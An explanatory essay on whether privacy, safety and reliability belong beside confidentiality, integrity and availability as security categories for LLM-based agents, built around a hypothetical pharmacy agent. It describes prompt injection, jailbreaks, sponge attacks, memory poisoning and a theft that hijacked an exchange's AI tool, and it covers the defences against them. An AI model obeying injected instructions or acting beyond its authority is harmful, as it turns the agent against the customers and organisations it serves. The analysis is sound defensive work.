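# Do privacy, safety and reliability belong among the security categories for systems built on large language models?

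## What do confidentiality, integrity and availability cover, and what is an LLM-integrated system?

Information security means protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from harm. For about fifty years, practitioners have sorted that harm under three headings, known together as the triad. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those authorised to have it. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information or systems. Availability means that authorised users can reach information and services when they need them. Typical breaches of the three are, respectively, a stolen customer list, a forged bank balance and a website knocked offline.

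Confidentiality, integrity and availability were developed as security categories for computers that stored information and provided it on request. Companies now connect large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, to mailboxes, payment systems and databases, and let them act there. Such a system can send a message, spend money or alter a record before anyone has reviewed the action. Some of the resulting harm does not fit neatly into the three categories, which raises the question of whether privacy, safety and reliability belong beside them. The answer depends largely on what the three existing categories mean, and the official texts do not fully agree on their meanings.

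### Where the triad comes from, and how the official texts define it

The best-known early statement of the three categories is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which sorted security violations into the unauthorised release of information, the unauthorised modification of it and the unauthorised denial of its use. James Anderson had made much the same division in a 1972 report. Steve Lipner coined the abbreviation "CIA", from the initials of the modern names, around 1986. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to information stored in a computer, and each of their violations involves somebody without permission either doing something or stopping somebody with permission from doing it.

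The U.S. Code defines the triad in its *Definitions* for federal information security and uses it to define an incident. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", including the means of protecting personal privacy and proprietary information. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and includes authenticity (information is genuine) and non-repudiation (nobody can later deny having sent or done something). Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". Two of the three candidate words therefore already appear in the statute, privacy under confidentiality and "reliable" under availability, though "reliable" there describes access to information and not the quality of what a system does with it.

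The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards for the federal government, turned these definitions into a rating scheme. Its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually cited as FIPS 199, repeats the statutory wording and then defines a loss of each property. A loss of confidentiality is an unauthorised disclosure, a loss of integrity is an unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability is a disruption of access or use. Congress wrote "improper", but NIST's definitions of loss use "unauthorized". A clerk who is allowed to edit records and gets one wrong has arguably made an improper change, but hardly an unauthorised one. This difference matters much more when software has standing permission to edit every record.

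The international definitions differ again. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published them in *Information technology — Security techniques — Information security management systems — Overview and vocabulary* (2018), known as ISO/IEC 27000. Confidentiality and availability resemble their American counterparts, but integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness". This definition doesn't mention permission, so a typing error damages integrity just as a forgery does.

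According to a note to the 2018 edition's definition of information security, other properties, including authenticity, accountability and reliability, "can also be involved". The edition defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results", which is far broader than reliable access. The note is the closest any of the three texts comes to including privacy, safety or reliability by name, but it only allows an organisation to consider reliability. The definition itself still covers only confidentiality, integrity and availability. The vocabulary has no entry for privacy or safety.

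The note may now be gone. In July 2026 a new edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security management systems — Overview* (2026), replaced the old one. ISO's final draft of it, from that spring, keeps the three definitions word for word but has neither the note nor an entry for reliability. In *ISO/IEC 27000* (2026), a specialist commentary on the standard, IsecT attributes the shorter glossary to a general ISO policy decision. It counts twelve defined terms in the new edition, down from 77 in the 2018 edition, and seven of the twelve come from other standards, without their notes. Reliability seems to have been dropped as part of this general shortening, and there is no sign that anyone specifically meant to exclude it.

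### What a category is for

Security people use several other terms with some precision. An asset is anything of value that needs protection, such as a hospital's patient files. ISO's 2018 vocabulary defines a threat as the "potential cause of an unwanted incident". A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit, and a control is any measure that modifies risk, such as a lock, a password or a written policy. An adversary is a person or group that attacks on purpose. If the files are in a cabinet without a lock, the missing lock is the vulnerability, and a thief is both a threat and an adversary. A burst pipe above the cabinet is also a threat, although no adversary is involved, and ISO includes error and flood as well as attack among its examples of threats.

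The triad first helps people find threats. For each asset, an analyst asks what would happen if the wrong people saw it, if somebody altered it, or if nobody could reach it. Radack (2004), in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, a NIST bulletin explaining the standard, describes the more administrative steps that follow for a federal agency. The agency rates each system by category and starts from that rating when choosing controls. It adjusts the controls to local conditions and tests whether they work, and then an official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Agencies must also assign responsibility for security to appropriate officials and report to Congress in comparable terms. A kind of harm that has no category can be missed at every one of these steps without anyone having decided to ignore it.

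The rating itself is simple. For each type of information the agency writes down a security category, SC:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

Each impact is low if a loss would have a limited effect on the organisation or on individuals, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. Only confidentiality can also be "not applicable", for public information. A system that holds several types of information takes the highest value among them for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

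NIST's example is a power plant whose control system holds live sensor data and routine office paperwork. Leaked sensor readings would do no harm, but false or missing ones could be disastrous, so the sensor data rates "not applicable" for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The paperwork rates low on all three. The system takes the higher rating in each category, which gives it low confidentiality, high integrity and high availability. The scheme also allows for judgement, and the managers in the example raise confidentiality to moderate because an intruder could learn something from the system's own internal information.

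The NIST scheme also covers death and loss of privacy, but as consequences of a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability rather than as separate categories. NIST counts loss of life among the effects that make an impact high, and a footnote lists loss of legally protected privacy among the possible harms to individuals. The scheme does not cover a death that follows from none of those three losses, though NIST lets agencies add their own "security designators".

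In another footnote, NIST grants that running programs need protection as well as information, and that agencies could rate them separately. "In the interest of simplification", it assumes that the ratings of the information already capture the worst case. That assumption was fair for a payroll database in 2004, but it is less obviously fair for a system whose main danger is what it does.

### How an LLM-integrated system works

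On its own, an LLM takes in text and produces text. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, observe that many failures of a standalone model therefore end at its output, unless a person or another program acts on what it wrote. An LLM-integrated system is an application in which an LLM reads data or triggers functions, and other parts of the application can act on its output. Such a system is an agent when it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

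In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber security agencies from five countries describe an agentic AI system as a model combined with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The system is meant to run "without continuous human intervention".

Imagine an online pharmacy that has handed its customer service to an agent of this kind. The agent reads customers' email, looks up orders, issues refunds, repeats prescriptions and edits customer records. Nobody approves the individual steps. (The six agencies advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so the pharmacy has already gone well past official advice.) One morning a customer writes that her inhaler arrived cracked, asks for her money back and mentions that she has moved house. What happens next goes roughly like this:

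1. The surrounding software assembles the model's input. It contains the pharmacy's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, any notes saved from earlier dealings with this customer, and her email.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is a request that other software run a function. Here it asks for the customer's recent orders. The model cannot open the database itself; it only writes out the request. Ordinary software confirms that the agent has permission to use the function, and runs it.
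3. The software adds the result to the input: one inhaler, with its date and price.
4. From this longer input the model produces another tool call, for a refund of that price. The software pays the money and adds a confirmation.
5. The model requests a change of address in the customer's record, then a reply to her email. When it produces no further tool calls the loop ends, and the software saves a short note for next time. That note is the agent's memory.

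The software in step 2 checks whether the agent may issue refunds at all, but not whether this refund makes sense. An action that passes this check is authorised, even if nobody wanted it.

The agent uses each result to make its next decision. If the lookup returns a different customer's order, the agent will probably refund the wrong amount, write a confused reply and save a false note, which will still be there when the customer next writes. Baek and colleagues trace attacks along the same path. A hostile input changes a decision, the decision changes a memory or triggers a tool, the tool changes something in the outside world, and the agent later treats that change as fact.

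Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that ran attacks and released code or data. Most of the evidence concerns prompts, memory and tools in single agents, with less on attacks that persist or unfold over a long time. The pharmacy's agent works alone, so it falls mostly within the better-studied area, but there is less evidence about attacks such as a false note that does its damage months later.

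### Prompt injection

The pharmacy's agent must read email from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. In prompt injection, text placed in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text to the model (direct injection) or put it in something the system will fetch by itself, such as a web page or a document (indirect injection). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that targets an email-monitoring agent and gets it to download malware.

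Older software can defend fairly well against this sort of trick. A well-built database program receives commands through one channel and customer data through another, so if a customer enters a command in the surname box, the program stores it as a surname. An LLM receives the pharmacy's instructions, the customer's email and the results of every lookup through one channel, as a single sequence of text, and computes its continuation from the whole sequence. Developers insert markers to show which part came from whom, and they train models to give the developer's part more weight. These measures help, but they produce a learned tendency rather than a rule that the software enforces, so clever or merely unusual wording can overcome them.

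The pharmacy also couldn't have its agent ignore every request that arrives in an email, because acting on such requests is the agent's job. "Please refund my inhaler" is data about what a customer wants and also, in effect, an instruction. The pharmacy wants to separate the requests this customer may properly make from those she may not, but no marker in the text can settle which are which, because that depends on meaning and context.

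When an injection works, the attacker can act with the agent's permissions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to act for them. The agencies add that the logs then look legitimate, because a trusted agent did make the request.

### Three plain losses and a harder case

The triad easily covers many of the pharmacy's possible problems. For example, a man might email a complaint about a late parcel and include an instruction to send him his former wife's order history. If the agent complies, he learns what medicines she takes, which is a loss of confidentiality.

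Suppose instead that an injected instruction deletes the penicillin allergy from another customer's record. The person who injected it had no right to change the record, so this is a loss of integrity under any of the official definitions. The impact would be high on NIST's scale because the customer could be prescribed penicillin and die.

An attacker could compromise availability by sending the agent thousands of long, muddled emails, each of which sets off dozens of tool calls. The agent would use up its computing budget by ten in the morning, and customers would be unable to get their repeat prescriptions. The agencies' guidance calls this a sponge attack.

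Suppose a customer writes that her doctor has stopped one of her tablets and asks for a repeat of the others. The agent reorders all of them, including the one that was stopped. She takes the tablets as labelled and ends up in hospital. No adversary was involved. The agent had permission for every tool call, the order record accurately shows what the pharmacy sent, and the service ran all day. With some effort, one could still class this as an integrity failure, but many people would use a different term, and there are three obvious candidates.

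Privacy means a system collects, infers, uses and shares personal information in ways appropriate to the people it concerns. Safety means the system does not cause unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. Reliability means the system consistently does its task correctly under stated conditions. Should these three be added to confidentiality, integrity and availability as security categories for LLM-integrated systems, can the existing categories be broadened to cover them, or would a different kind of list work better?

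## Can the three classic categories be read broadly enough?

A defender of the triad would class the pharmacy's stopped tablet as a loss of integrity and see no need for a fourth category. Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe what an organisation loses, however it loses it. Phishing and ransomware became common long after Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, and practitioners fitted them into the same three categories. On this view, prompt injection is another way to lose confidentiality, integrity or availability.

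### The case for leaving the triad alone

Burke, Capotondi and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, map the effects of LLM failures directly onto the triad. They count outputs corrupted by accident as a loss of integrity, so a wrong answer qualifies even without an attacker. They also count running up an excessive bill as a loss of availability. They start with the usual three categories but mention that misuse and loss of privacy could be added, an idea they take from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

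There is also a practical argument for reading the three categories broadly. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, can be fitted to one kind of system with a set of adjustments called an overlay. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* points out that many organisations already apply these controls and have procedures for planning and assessing them. They can therefore manage AI with "methods similar to those required for any type of software". A hospital that installs an agent, for example, can use the assessors it already employs. A new category would need new controls and assessments, and the hospital would have to put somebody in charge of them.

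NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays: for generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. NIST says they focus on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability "of information and users". Including users is odd, because a user's affairs can be confidential but it is hard to say what the availability of a user would be. NIST may mean that harm to people counts as well as harm to data, which would widen the triad considerably, or the phrase may just be loosely worded.

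NIST called the project COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) until 20 October 2026. It is now called COSIS because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The five use cases have not changed.

NIST has not released any of the overlays. Its project page has a concept paper from August 2025 and a January 2026 annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI (systems that score or forecast, such as those that screen loan applications), but no draft for either kind of agent system. NIST has chosen the triad for agents but has not yet shown which controls would stop a bad refund.

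### One game for all three properties

Cryptographers make words like "secure" exact by describing a game in which an imaginary attacker with stated powers tries to make a system fail. They call the system secure if no efficient attacker does much better than a baseline. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, apply this method to language models and agents, and argue that the triad can characterise both safety and security. They define safety as protection from harm that comes from the model's own shortcomings, with no attacker involved. Safety in this sense overlaps a good deal with reliability.

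They read all three categories broadly. Confidentiality covers the privacy of training data and of users' data. Integrity covers responses that are "incorrect, unreliable, or tampered". Availability means that the system runs without degradation for its legitimate users.

The central device is a predicate, written φ, which takes a prompt, its context and the system's result, and returns true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. For the pharmacy, the prompt might be a customer's email, the context the standing instructions and order history, and the result a reply or a tool call. In a simple version of the security game, the attacker can inspect the finished model and choose both the prompt and the context:

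1. The system trains a model over several rounds, on data drawn from a vast pool called the source. The attacker cannot touch this stage.
2. The attacker, A, studies the model and picks the inputs: (context, prompt) ← A(model, source).
3. The model responds: result ← INFER(prompt, context, model).
4. If φ(prompt, context, result) is true, the game returns 0 and the attacker has lost. Otherwise it returns 1.

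The baseline comes from a second game, for what Villa and colleagues call completeness. Here, whatever picks the inputs has no access to the model. A system is p-complete if its results satisfy φ with probability at least p. The attacker's advantage is then

Adv = Pr[security game returns 1] − (1 − p)

and the system is secure to level ε if Adv ≤ ε for every efficient attacker. Suppose the pharmacy's agent gets 98% of requests right when left alone, and an attacker can make it fail 30% of the time. The advantage is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28, which is bad. The full version of the game can also let the attacker poison the training data. A further predicate then rules out trivial wins, such as training the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it about elephants.

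A leaked order history, a forged refund and a refusal to answer all make φ false, so a single game covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. But the game returns only one bit, so an analyst who wants to know which property failed has to break φ into parts. Villa and colleagues do this with one model that proposes results and another that vets them. They prove that if both parts are complete and secure, the combination is too.

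They treat confidentiality as part of φ partly because the strictest alternative definition doesn't work. It would require that nobody could tell whether a model had learned from any particular item of training data, and they show that a classifier meeting this requirement could not learn to tell cats from dogs.

Defined this way, the triad seems very general, but Villa and colleagues state that φ is "not implementable". Nobody can write a program that decides, for every email and every reply, whether the reply was correct, useful and harmless. The definition specifies what it would mean for the agent to be secure, but the pharmacy can't use it to check whether the agent is secure.

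The framework also keeps reliability as a separate number, under whatever name. An agent that fails every request has a p of 0. No attacker can make it worse, so the advantage is 1 − 1 = 0 and the agent counts as perfectly secure. The mathematics is still sound, because Villa and colleagues require completeness as well as security. The quantity p is very close to what most engineers mean by reliability, and the framework needs it alongside the security score.

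Even the distinction between mistake and attack is less sharp than it appears in the two games. The baseline game allows any efficient procedure to choose the email, including one that writes crude injections. An injection that works without any knowledge of the model therefore lowers p and does not add to the attacker's advantage.

### What integrity meant to bookkeepers

Integrity is the category that must be read most broadly if the triad is to cover agents, and people were reading it broadly long before agents existed. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that armed forces worry mainly about disclosure, while businesses worry mainly about fraud and error. They took their remedies from bookkeeping.

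One remedy is the well-formed transaction, which lets users change data only through procedures that keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, every payment out of cash needs a matching entry in another account, so a change to only one balance shows up when somebody checks the books.

Clark and Wilson's other remedy, separation of duty, divides a task among several people. One employee authorises a purchase, another records that the goods arrived, a third records the invoice and a fourth pays. This is meant to keep the records in agreement with the world, which Clark and Wilson called external consistency. A computer can check that its figures balance, but not that the goods are in the warehouse. If different people vouch for each stage, they would have to conspire to get the company to pay for goods that never arrived.

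On this reading, the stopped tablet is an integrity failure. The pharmacy's list of repeat medicines no longer matched what the doctor had prescribed, and the agent had an email reporting the mismatch.

Clark and Wilson's safeguards fit an agent badly. They wanted somebody to certify that any procedure accepting raw input would either turn it into valid data or reject it, for every possible input. Nobody can certify what an LLM will do with every possible email. The pharmacy could certify the refund function, which might refuse any sum above the price paid, but not the LLM's decision to call it. The agent also does the jobs that were once split between clerks, since it reads the complaint, accepts it and pays the refund. Adding a second agent to approve refunds would help less than adding a second clerk, because two copies of the same LLM reading the same email are likely to make the same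 mistake.

Specialists argued at the time over what "integrity" covered. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records an October 1987 meeting, held in response to Clark and Wilson, to work towards a model of information integrity. The question was still open in January 1989, when NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* included papers on terminology and data quality.

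### Integrity for agents

The security writer Bruce Schneier now reads integrity very broadly. Schneier's *The Age of Integrity* (2025) starts with the narrow sense, that nobody tampers with data, and its examples include murdering someone by deleting an allergy from their medical record. In the broad sense, data is correct from collection to deletion, and honest mistakes count as failures. Schneier also classes prompt injection as an integrity violation, and calls integrity the biggest security problem for anyone building an AI system.

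Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025) divides the idea into four:

- Input integrity concerns the quality and authenticity of what enters a system. It failed at Facebook in 2021, when a single mistaken command caused a global outage.
- Processing integrity means that the system turns inputs into outputs correctly. Its failure in a control room contributed to the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, which affected 55 million people.
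- Storage integrity means that information stays correct while it is stored or sent. A corrupted database file grounded departing flights across the United States in 2023.
- Contextual integrity, a term from privacy theory, means that information flows in ways that suit its setting. A smart speaker that turns family conversation into advertising profiles violates it, however accurate the profiles are.

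With the fourth, privacy has moved from confidentiality, where the U.S. Code puts it, to integrity.

Baek and colleagues divide integrity more strictly. Their survey calls the triad fundamental to agent security and then adds these properties:

- Goal integrity: the agent pursues its authorised objective, and no adversary redirects it.
- State and knowledge integrity: nobody without authority alters the agent's memory, observations or retrieved documents.
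- Action and authorisation integrity: the agent's actions stay within its delegated authority and the security policy, even when it combines several tools.
- Interaction and trust integrity: the agent treats information and instructions according to where they came from and what authority the sender has.
- Oversight and accountability: supervisors can see consequential actions, trace them to someone and stop them.
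- Physical safety: an agent that acts on the physical world does not cause injury, damage or unsafe conditions.

When labelling particular threats, the survey keeps confidentiality and availability but replaces "integrity" with the four narrower kinds. Baek and colleagues list physical safety separately because an authorised action can still be physically unsafe, as when a robot arm obeys a valid command while somebody's hand is in the way. The survey therefore starts from the triad but ends up with eight labels, one of which is a kind of safety.

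### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance and hijacked one of the exchange's AI tools during the theft. The case is a fair test of whether the three classic categories can still describe a very large loss when the attack involves the victim's AI.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's incident report. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and whom he worked with. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several interviews with a company that did not exist, ending with a coding test that contained malware.

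On 20 October the attackers used the compromised computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of systems used by two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they drained more than 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets, then took bitcoin and other currencies.

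In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), a security expert says that Binance's own AI tools became part of the attack, exposing the risks of fake interviews and poor security around AI at work. The three classic categories cover this attack well. The stolen credentials are a loss of confidentiality, and the tampered tool, the hijacked machines and the unauthorised transfers are losses of integrity.

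Whether the transfers violated integrity depends on the definition used. By ISO's standard of accuracy and completeness, they are hard to fault, because the public ledgers correctly record that the coins moved. NIST's wording, about unauthorised modification, fits much better, as does Baek and colleagues' action and authorisation integrity. In the Korean-language column *A Record Unauthorised Withdrawal of 8.4 Trillion Won: Was AI Used?*, the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) reports Binance's explanation that its private keys had not leaked and that the attackers had exploited a gap in the approval system. Lee argues more generally that a valid login does not make the task legitimate.

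The categories help less with the AI tool itself. The attackers in Constantin's account may have planted instructions for the tool to find, or they may have posed as the engineer and typed requests into it. Either would be an integrity failure, but the remedies differ. The first calls for keeping untrusted text away from the tool's decisions, and the second calls for limiting what the tool will do for any one employee.

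Binance was also an easy case, because thieves acted without permission and the loss was obvious. It is good evidence that the triad still describes attacks that pass through an AI tool, but it tells us nothing about failures that don't involve a thief.

### Does integrity then cover everything?

If integrity means that the system does the right thing, every failure is a failure of integrity, and the word no longer distinguishes one kind of failure from another. Schneier and Ottenheimer's essay comes close to showing this. It ends with ten examples of integrity failures, six of which involved no attacker. One is the 2024 CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, which most people would call a loss of availability. Another is a ChatGPT bug that showed users other people's conversations, ordinarily considered a loss of confidentiality. The others include a fatal Boeing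 737 MAX crash and an image generator that kept drawing chief executives as white men.

A label that fits all of these is of little use to the people who have to act on it. An agency that rated its new agent "high" for integrity would learn only that something could go badly wrong. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting under Schneier's essay, prefers a narrower definition, under which false data keeps its integrity as long as it arrives unaltered.

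The natural reply is that a broad category does no harm if its parts are narrow enough to test. For several parts this is plainly right:

| Kind of integrity | A failure at the pharmacy | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A disk fault changes a digit in a dose | Compare the file with a checksum, a short code computed from the original |
| State and knowledge | A stranger's email plants a false note in the agent's memory | Trace each saved note back to its source |
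| Action and authorisation | The agent refunds more than the customer paid | Compare each refund with the payment |
| Interaction and trust | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice | Plant harmless instructions in invoices and count how often the agent follows them |
| Goal | An email sets the agent to promoting a rival shop | Run the same tasks with and without the email |
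| Interpretation | The agent misunderstands which tablet the doctor stopped | Ask somebody who knows the right answer |

Some of these tests already exist as working software. Villa and colleagues describe FIDES, a system that attaches confidentiality and integrity labels to all the data an agent handles and checks fixed policies before each tool call. If a plan breaks a policy, the system looks for another plan or stops. Progent lets users write rules about which tool calls an agent may make. Both systems treat integrity as something a program can check, which counts against the view that the word has lost all content.

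FIDES and Progent have limits, though. Villa and colleagues say it is unclear how often FIDES stops. Progent depends on its rules, which people write by hand and get wrong. It also does not address attacks on the agent's text output, so a harmful reply could reach a customer.

The reply fails on the last row of the table. Schneier and Barath Raghavan's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) calls for "semantic integrity", which would mean verifying a system's interpretation of data as well as the data. It then asks, "how do you checksum a thought?" Nobody has a good answer yet. A checksum needs an original to compare with, and a refund limit works because somebody wrote it down. Whether the agent understood a rambling email correctly is the same sort of question as whether φ is true, and nobody can program φ.

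The testable kinds of integrity also miss some failures. Baek and colleagues define goal integrity as the absence of redirection by an adversary, state integrity as the absence of unauthorised changes, and action integrity as compliance with authority and policy. In the case of the stopped tablet, nobody redirected the agent or tampered with its memory, and it had permission to reorder. Physical safety doesn't clearly apply either, because they reserve it for agents that act on physical environments, and this one only places orders.

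The pharmacy could bring the case back under action integrity with a rule that the agent must never reorder a medicine the customer says a doctor has stopped. That rule would be good and easy enough to test, but somebody has to think of it first. Security categories are supposed to help people think of such rules before a customer ends up in hospital.

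## Who has already added categories, and which ones?

People have been trying to add categories to the triad since at least the early 1990s. The best-known attempt came from Donn Parker, an American researcher who spent decades studying computer crime. In *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy*, Parker (1995) presented a full list of six elements and argued that the triad left out many losses that security people ought to prevent. Most accounts date the list to a 1998 book by mistake.

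### Parker's six elements

Parker kept confidentiality, integrity and availability, and added possession, authenticity and utility. Each addition came with a case drawn from real losses:

- Possession means having control of information. A recently fired supervisor helps burglars steal every copy of a company's master files, backups included, and they demand a ransom. If they never read the files, nothing confidential has got out, but the company has still lost them.
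- Authenticity means that information is genuine and matches the facts. A distributor gets the text of a book from an obscure publisher, puts a famous publisher's name on it and sells it abroad. The text is complete, but the name is false.
- Utility means that information is useful for its purpose. Somebody encrypts the only copy of a valuable file and then accidentally erases the key. The file is still there, and nobody can use it.

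Parker took the meanings from a dictionary, so integrity meant only that information is whole and sound, which is much narrower than Schneier's meaning. Whether information was true came under authenticity, so Parker would probably have put the pharmacy's stopped tablet there, because the repeat list was out of date. Parker also listed abusive acts, based partly on more than 3,500 cases of computer abuse. One entry, "misuse or fail to use as required", fairly describes what the agent did with the customer's email.

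Parker's talk also gives a test for whether an element belongs on the list. An element must be on the list if it is the only one that covers a loss security people agree they should prevent. Parker applied this test to six cases, one for each element.

The categories are less distinct than Parker claimed. In the ransom case, Parker concedes that the company's access to its files is delayed until it pays or gets them back, which most people would call a loss of availability. Parker also admits that every loss of confidentiality involves some loss of exclusive possession. A stolen laptop makes a better case for possession as a separate category. If the thief wants only the hardware and never looks at the data, and the owner has a backup, the data remains confidential and available.

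Whether utility is a separate category depends on how one defines availability. Parker held that an encrypted file nobody can decrypt is available but useless. ISO defines availability as being "accessible and usable" on demand, so by that definition the file is unavailable.

### Why most people kept three

Parker meant his list to rebuild the foundations of the field, but it never replaced the triad. When he died, CERIAS (2021), a security research centre at Purdue University, wrote that "some circles" knew the model as the Parkerian Hexad.

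Parker blamed governments, which had dominated the early development of information security. In a democracy, Parker argued, government information belongs to the public, and the only question is whether to keep it secret. Businesses sell information, so a pirated copy of a program is a loss to them even though the program was never secret. This may explain why the early lists left out possession, but not why businesses also kept using the triad.

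Some practitioners thought the triad already covered the additions. In *The Parkerian Hexad*, Caute_cautim (2020) asked members of a forum run by ISC2, which certifies security professionals, what they thought of Parker's model. One replied that lost possession is a loss of confidentiality, that authenticity is a refinement of integrity, and that a lost key is a loss of availability. Another wanted to reduce the triad to two categories, arguing that integrity is a special case of availability.

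Only one person firmly defended Parker's model, pointing out that a cloud provider can lock customers out of their own data, and that a hosting company may register a customer's domain in its own name and hold it hostage at renewal time. A handful of forum posts is too little evidence to explain the habits of a whole profession. But one member said that new categories would have more impact if they did not fit into the old ones, and that applies well beyond Parker's model.

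Parker had paired availability with utility, integrity with authenticity, and confidentiality with possession, which made the six elements easy to fold into three. *Possession* (Otto, 2025), a master's thesis that argues for adding possession to current security models, also finds strong overlaps within each pair and describes the triad as the most widely accepted model.

*An Axiology of Information Security for Futuristic Neuroprostheses*, a paper on the security of implants that connect to the nervous system, calls the triad the simplest and best-known framework of its kind and an unsurpassed teaching tool. But it also sees limits to using the triad to design comprehensive security.

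### Systems that can injure people

Engineers of cyber-physical systems, such as power grids and insulin pumps, had a more pressing reason to look beyond the triad. Software in these systems senses and controls physical things, so a mistake can kill somebody even if no information leaks.

NIST's 2017 framework for cyber-physical systems lists security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience (the ability to withstand a disturbance and recover from it) as separate concerns under trustworthiness. It therefore includes all three of the categories now proposed for LLM-integrated systems, but places them alongside security rather than within it.

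NIST's guide to securing industrial control systems similarly puts human safety first in a plant, followed by the process itself, whereas data protection usually comes first in an office network. The guide also treats reliability as a basic requirement that security measures must not undermine.

Security and safety can also conflict. Locking an account after five wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but it could be disastrous if someone is trying to shut down an overheating boiler. Engineers who list safety separately from security can record this conflict and decide which should take priority, whereas if they had treated safety as part of security, the lockout would look like an improvement.

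The pharmacy's agent can physically affect people even without a robot arm, because it sends them tablets that they swallow. In that respect, it is more like the insulin pump than the payroll database.

### NIST's two answers for AI

NIST treats privacy, safety and reliability very differently in two lists it has published, one for people who study attacks on AI and the other for people who manage AI's risks.

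The list of attacks comes from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also known as NIST AI 100-2. They classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. The objectives do the job that the triad does elsewhere. For predictive AI there are three:

- In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system, for example with inputs that take an enormous amount of computation.
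- In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system perform badly at its intended task, in a way that suits the attacker. Researchers have altered stop signs so that a vision system reads them as speed limits.
- In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted or proprietary information, such as training data or the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training).

NIST replaces confidentiality with "privacy" in the triad rather than adding privacy as a fourth category. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers in this field tend to use "privacy" for both concepts. Stealing a company's model weights therefore counts as a privacy compromise, even though the weights may not be about anybody.

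For generative AI, they add a fourth objective, misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. The attacker often does this with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what it would normally refuse. If someone persuades a chatbot to write malware, the harm falls on whoever receives it, while the owner's information has not leaked or changed and the service still works.

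Misuse is a useful category, though integrity may already cover it. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as making a system perform badly at its intended task in a way that suits the attacker, and a chatbot that writes malware against its owner's rules fits that definition. They seem to have separated misuse because developers defend against it differently, which may be a good reason to list it separately.

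The four categories group attacks by the attacker's objective rather than method, so prompt injection appears under all of them. The index of attacks has a fifth heading at the same level, for supply chain attacks, which is based on method instead. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with a model before the victim installs it.

Vassilev and colleagues expressly exclude failures that have no attacker, so their taxonomy does not cover the stopped tablet. They acknowledge that flaws in design and implementation can cause problems such as inaccuracy, but treat those flaws as out of scope. They also leave conventional attacks on the surrounding computers to older taxonomies, which would cover most of the Binance theft.

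NIST's taxonomy does not dismiss accidents as unimportant. It says that resistance to attack may matter for safety and other qualities of a trustworthy system, but is neither a complete solution to any of them nor a subset of one. It describes how these things fit together as still a subject for research. NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but its page for the March 2025 edition lists no successor.

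The list for risk managers is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide whose first version appeared in January 2023. It gives seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST places the triad under the third of these. It lists privacy and safety separately and pairs reliability with validity, which it treats as the base for all the rest. A manager using this framework could record the stopped tablet as a failure of reliability, and probably of safety, without having to define integrity.

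Vassilev and colleagues point out that optimising a system to resist attacks may make it less accurate and less fair, and that it may be impossible to maximise all these qualities at once. An organisation therefore has to choose between them, and it can choose more sensibly if the characteristics are kept separate and each has its own measurement.

Broad frameworks, however, give security teams less help in working out which attacks to test for. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) complain that the Risk Management Framework is not detailed enough for that daily work.

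### Three newer lists

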